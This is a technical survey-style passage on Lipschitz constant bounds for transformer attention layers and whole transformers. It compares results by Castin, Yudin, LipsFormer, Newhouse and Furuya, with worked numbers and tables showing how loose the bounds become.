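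L2 attention has a global Lipschitz constant for each sequence length n. The Euclidean bound grows roughly as √n log n. Excluding the factors for weight norms and head width, it is about 115 for 100 tokens and 591 for 1,000. In the ∞-norm, the bound grows only as log n. Kim and colleagues used the bound to build invertible attention layers, since x + g(x) is invertible whenever g has a Lipschitz constant below 1.

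### Local bounds for ordinary attention

Most transformers kept the dot product, so later work bounded its slope on limited inputs. Suppose that no token is longer than R, and write A for KᵀQ/√k. Castin and colleagues proved that

ℓ ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

which grows as R² with the size of the tokens and as √n with their number. They also gave a bound that does not depend on n, based on earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues:

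ℓ ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) later tightened the first bound to ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²). The table compares the three bounds when ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are 1.

| Tokens | Longest token R | First bound | Tightened version | Bound without n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 387 | 300 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,469 | 2,010 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

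The factor √n arises because one token can affect every output. If all n tokens attend only to the same token, moving that token by δ moves each of the n outputs by δ, for a total Euclidean distance of √n δ. Castin and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any realistic text length. The bound without n is smaller only for very long texts or very small token vectors. In language models, each token usually attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and for this masked version the first bound has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

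They then measured the slope of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. On most of this text, the slope grew roughly as n^(1/4), so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long, whereas √n growth would have quadrupled it. With artificial inputs, in which one token stood apart from a tight cluster of all the others, the slope grew as √n. In trained GPT-2, however, the slope could grow faster than √n even on real text, apparently because the token vectors were larger in longer passages, so R was not fixed.

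Most transformers control R by normalising every token to a standard size before attention. But normalisation has no global ℓ either. Rescaling a vector of length 0.001 to length 1 stretches a small change perpendicular to it by a factor of 1,000, and this factor grows without limit as the vector shrinks. Normalisation therefore moves the problem from very large inputs to very small ones. In practice, programs add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the slope bounded but possibly very large.

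*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded set loses little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. In *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) prove that a whole transformer with a fixed text length and inputs in a bounded, closed set has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of its blocks' local constants. Both arguments imply that the constant is finite, which is enough for some proofs, but a certificate also requires it to be small.

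### Using the attention shares

The bounds above depend only on the sizes of the weights and tokens. Yudin and colleagues added the shares themselves. If X is the matrix of all the tokens and P the matrix of shares, the slope at X is at most

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · s),

where s is the largest slope of softmax at any token's scores. They proved that this slope is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest shares. If two tokens have half each, the limit is 1/2, which is also the global constant of softmax in the Euclidean norm and, according to *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025), in every other p-norm. If the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is 0.02. If 196 tokens have equal shares, it is 0.005. Attention is therefore steepest when it is undecided between two tokens.

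Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on ViT-L, a transformer that classifies each image as a sequence of 196 patches. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it was clearly tighter than the earlier bounds in every layer and head. This advantage depends on the data, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, which is worse than √n. The bound also covers only the slope at one input. A certificate would need a limit on the shares that holds throughout a ball around that input, where they may become less concentrated.

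They also turned the result into a training penalty that pushes each token's shares towards either a single token or an even spread. On CIFAR-100, the penalty considerably reduced the slope of the whole network at the test images. It raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32.6% under an attack that changed each value by at most 2/255, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under a stronger attack with the same limit, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

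### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* redesigned an image transformer so that every part has a finite Lipschitz constant at the start of training. It divides each query, key and value by √(length² + ε), which keeps their lengths below 1, and multiplies the scores by a number τ. Its normalisation subtracts each token's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Every weight matrix starts with spectral norm 1, and each residual branch is multiplied by a small learned factor α.

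If the network has M residual branches, each with a constant of at most κ, and α = 1/M, the product bound is

(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ.

This doesn't grow with depth, but κ can be very large. The paper's bound for one attention layer grows with the square of the number of tokens and in proportion to τ/√ε. With 49 tokens, weight norms of 1, τ = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 58 million, and e raised to that power has 25 million digits. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the official code sets ε to 0, in which case the theorem gives no finite bound.

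A version of the design with 24 million weights reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet without warm-up, compared with 82.7% for the transformer it was based on. In shorter runs, training failed when either dot-product attention or standard normalisation was put back, or when α was raised to 0.4. The network reached 81.3% with L2 attention, compared with 81.6% with the new attention.

The Lipschitz guarantee is unlikely to explain the stable training. The best α in these tests was 0.2, far above 1/M. The network had 25 blocks with at least three residual branches each, so even if every branch were 1-Lipschitz, the product bound would be at least 1.2⁷⁵, or about 870,000. *LipsFormer* also placed no limit on the weights after the first step. The tests are better evidence that limiting the size of attention scores and residual branches stabilises training.

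### Bounding a whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues enforced the limits throughout training. They removed all normalisation and made two changes taken from the modular-norm work of Large and colleagues. They used the weighted average on residual connections, with weights 23/24 and 1/24 because the model has 24 connections, and they divided the attention scores by d, the number of entries in a query, instead of √d.

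They measure a change by the largest RMS change in any single token. In this norm, a change of size δ in each of n outputs has size δ overall, so the factor √n disappears.

To bound attention, write q, k and v for the sizes of the largest query, key and value. If they change by Δq, Δk and Δv, the output changes in two ways. The changed values contribute at most Δv, because the shares add up to 1. The changed shares contribute at most v times the total change in the shares. The dot product of two vectors with d entries is at most d times the product of their RMS sizes, so after division by d no score changes by more than Δq·k + q·Δk. Softmax doesn't enlarge this, so the total change is at most

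Δv + v(Δq·k + q·Δk).

If q, k and v are all at most 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz in the sum of the changes to the queries, keys and values. Dividing the scores by the usual √d instead of d would make both the scores and the bound's second term √d times larger. Queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so a change in the tokens counts three times in that sum, and Newhouse and colleagues divide the output by 3 to compensate.

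The bound for the whole model takes two passes. The first pass computes a limit m on the size of the tokens after each layer, starting from 1. The second multiplies the constants. Suppose every weight matrix has norm σ, in units where a norm of 1 preserves RMS size. The queries, keys and values then have size at most σm, and the constants of the two kinds of block are

attention: σ² · max(1, σ²m²), feed-forward: σ².

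The feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a GELU, divided by 1.1289, between them. Each residual connection multiplies the running bound by 23/24 plus 1/24 times the block's constant. If σ = 1, the tokens never grow, every block has a constant of at most 1, and the running bound stays at 1 for any depth.

The published formula for the feed-forward block divides by 1.1289 a second time, although the rescaled GELU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The resulting value is slightly too small to be a proved bound. For σ = 1, correcting the error raises the bound for the whole model by about 6%.

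### Keeping the weights within limits

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, limits their spectral norm when the updates are bounded. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds an update of spectral norm at most η, as Muon does, a spectral norm of w becomes at most w(1 − λη) + η. This exceeds w only when w < 1/λ, so the norm stops growing once it reaches 1/λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.1.

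Newhouse and colleagues compared this with stricter methods. Spectral normalisation shrinks the small singular values along with the large ones. Their method, the spectral soft cap, replaces every singular value s by s − αs³ and then adds back α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 barely changes. This needs only matrix multiplications. They choose α at each step to cancel the largest increase an update could have caused.

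In 2,400 small runs on image classifiers and on transformers trained on Shakespeare, Muon reached a lower loss at a given Lipschitz bound than AdamW did with the standard methods. Two of the image classifiers had the same accuracy of about 45% but bounds of 15 and 7,619. The one with the smaller bound stayed accurate under larger attacks. A transformer with 2 million weights and a bound below 2 correctly predicted the next character of Shakespeare 60% of the time.

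### Results with 145 million weights

The larger test trained a language model with 145 million weights on web text. The baseline comes from a public competition to train such a model as fast as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and σ is the limit on each weight matrix's norm.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
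| Competition baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Limited weights, σ = 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Limited weights, σ = 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Limited weights, σ = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Same design, no limit | none | 0.7 billion | training diverged | – |

The model with σ = 16 matched the baseline but needed four times as much text. The same architecture failed to train without the limits, as the last row shows. But σ = 16 was enough to make it train, so stability can't depend on a small Lipschitz bound.

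The figure for the LipsFormer design is probably too low. The design's attention bound depends on the square of the number of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues used 128, the number of entries in a head's vectors, in place of the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, each of the 12 attention layers would multiply the overall bound by about 64, raising it to about 10¹⁵¹.

Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about changes to the text. Each token's vector has RMS size at most 1, so swapping one token for another can move its vector by up to 2, and the bound allows the output scores to move by up to 20. But the scores in this model have RMS size at most about 8, so they can never move by more than about 16. The bound is informative only for smaller changes, such as noise or rounding in the vectors. A guarantee also has to use measured weight norms, because after Newhouse and colleagues normalised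 the weights with two rounds of power iteration, the true norms exceeded their targets by about 10%.

### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

The table applies the two passes with σ = 16 and every matrix at its limit to show how quickly the bound grows. It includes the division by 3 in the size of the attention output. One layer is an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

| After layer | Limit on token size | Lipschitz bound |
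|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 2 | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 3 | 100,000 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 12 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁷⁴ |

The result differs from the published 10²⁶⁴ because small differences in the weight norms compound over 24 blocks. The limit on token size grows 47-fold per layer, and its square enters every attention constant, so each layer multiplies the bound by a factor about 2,200 times larger than the previous layer's. If the tokens kept size 1 throughout, the same weights would give a bound of about 10⁵⁴. The other 220 or so powers of ten come from the possible growth of the tokens.

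On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the σ = 16 model was 160, while the first pass allows an RMS size of 10²⁰. Replacing the computed sizes with 160 lowers the bound to about 10¹⁰⁷. This is still far too large to be useful, and it is no longer a guarantee, because another text could produce larger values. The rest of the excess presumably comes from assuming that every signal aligns with the direction each matrix stretches most, which also makes the product bound loose in image classifiers.

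The upper bound of 10²⁶⁴ is therefore almost useless for judging how sensitive the model really is. We can't infer its sensitivity from the small activations either, because a function with small values can have a steep slope. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Newhouse and colleagues compared the sizes of activations, not slopes. Measuring the steepest slope on real text, as Castin and colleagues did for single layers, would give a lower bound to compare with 10²⁶⁴.

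### Attention as a gradient step

An alternative is to change the attention formula so that its constant is 1 even when the tokens are large. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, start from the function

log of the average of exp(x · Ay) over the tokens y,

where x is the token that asks the query. Its gradient is the attention output with Ay as both key and value. Its second derivative is the covariance of the vectors Ay, weighted by the attention shares, which generalises the variance in Kim and colleagues' proof. The function is convex, and its smoothness constant L is at most the largest ‖Ay‖². The layer subtracts η times the gradient from x. As in the residual layers built from gradient steps for image classifiers, the result is 1-Lipschitz in x as long as η is at most 2/L.

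For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with A = 1, the largest ‖Ay‖² is 100, so η can be at most 0.02. At x = 0, ordinary attention has a slope of about 66.7, and the new layer with η = 0.02 has a slope of about 1 − 0.02 × 66.7 = −0.33.

Furuya and colleagues prove that deep networks of such layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and Lipschitz in the other tokens. The constant of 1 holds only while the other tokens stay fixed. If they change too, as when someone edits the text, the constant is still finite but depends on the size of the tokens and, for a whole network, on its depth. The limit on η also depends on the largest token that can reach the layer, so a designer must first bound the activations.

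Large-scale training so far uses only part of this control. Newhouse and colleagues point to MuonClip, an optimizer for models with a trillion weights, which limits the query and key weights to stop attention scores from exploding.
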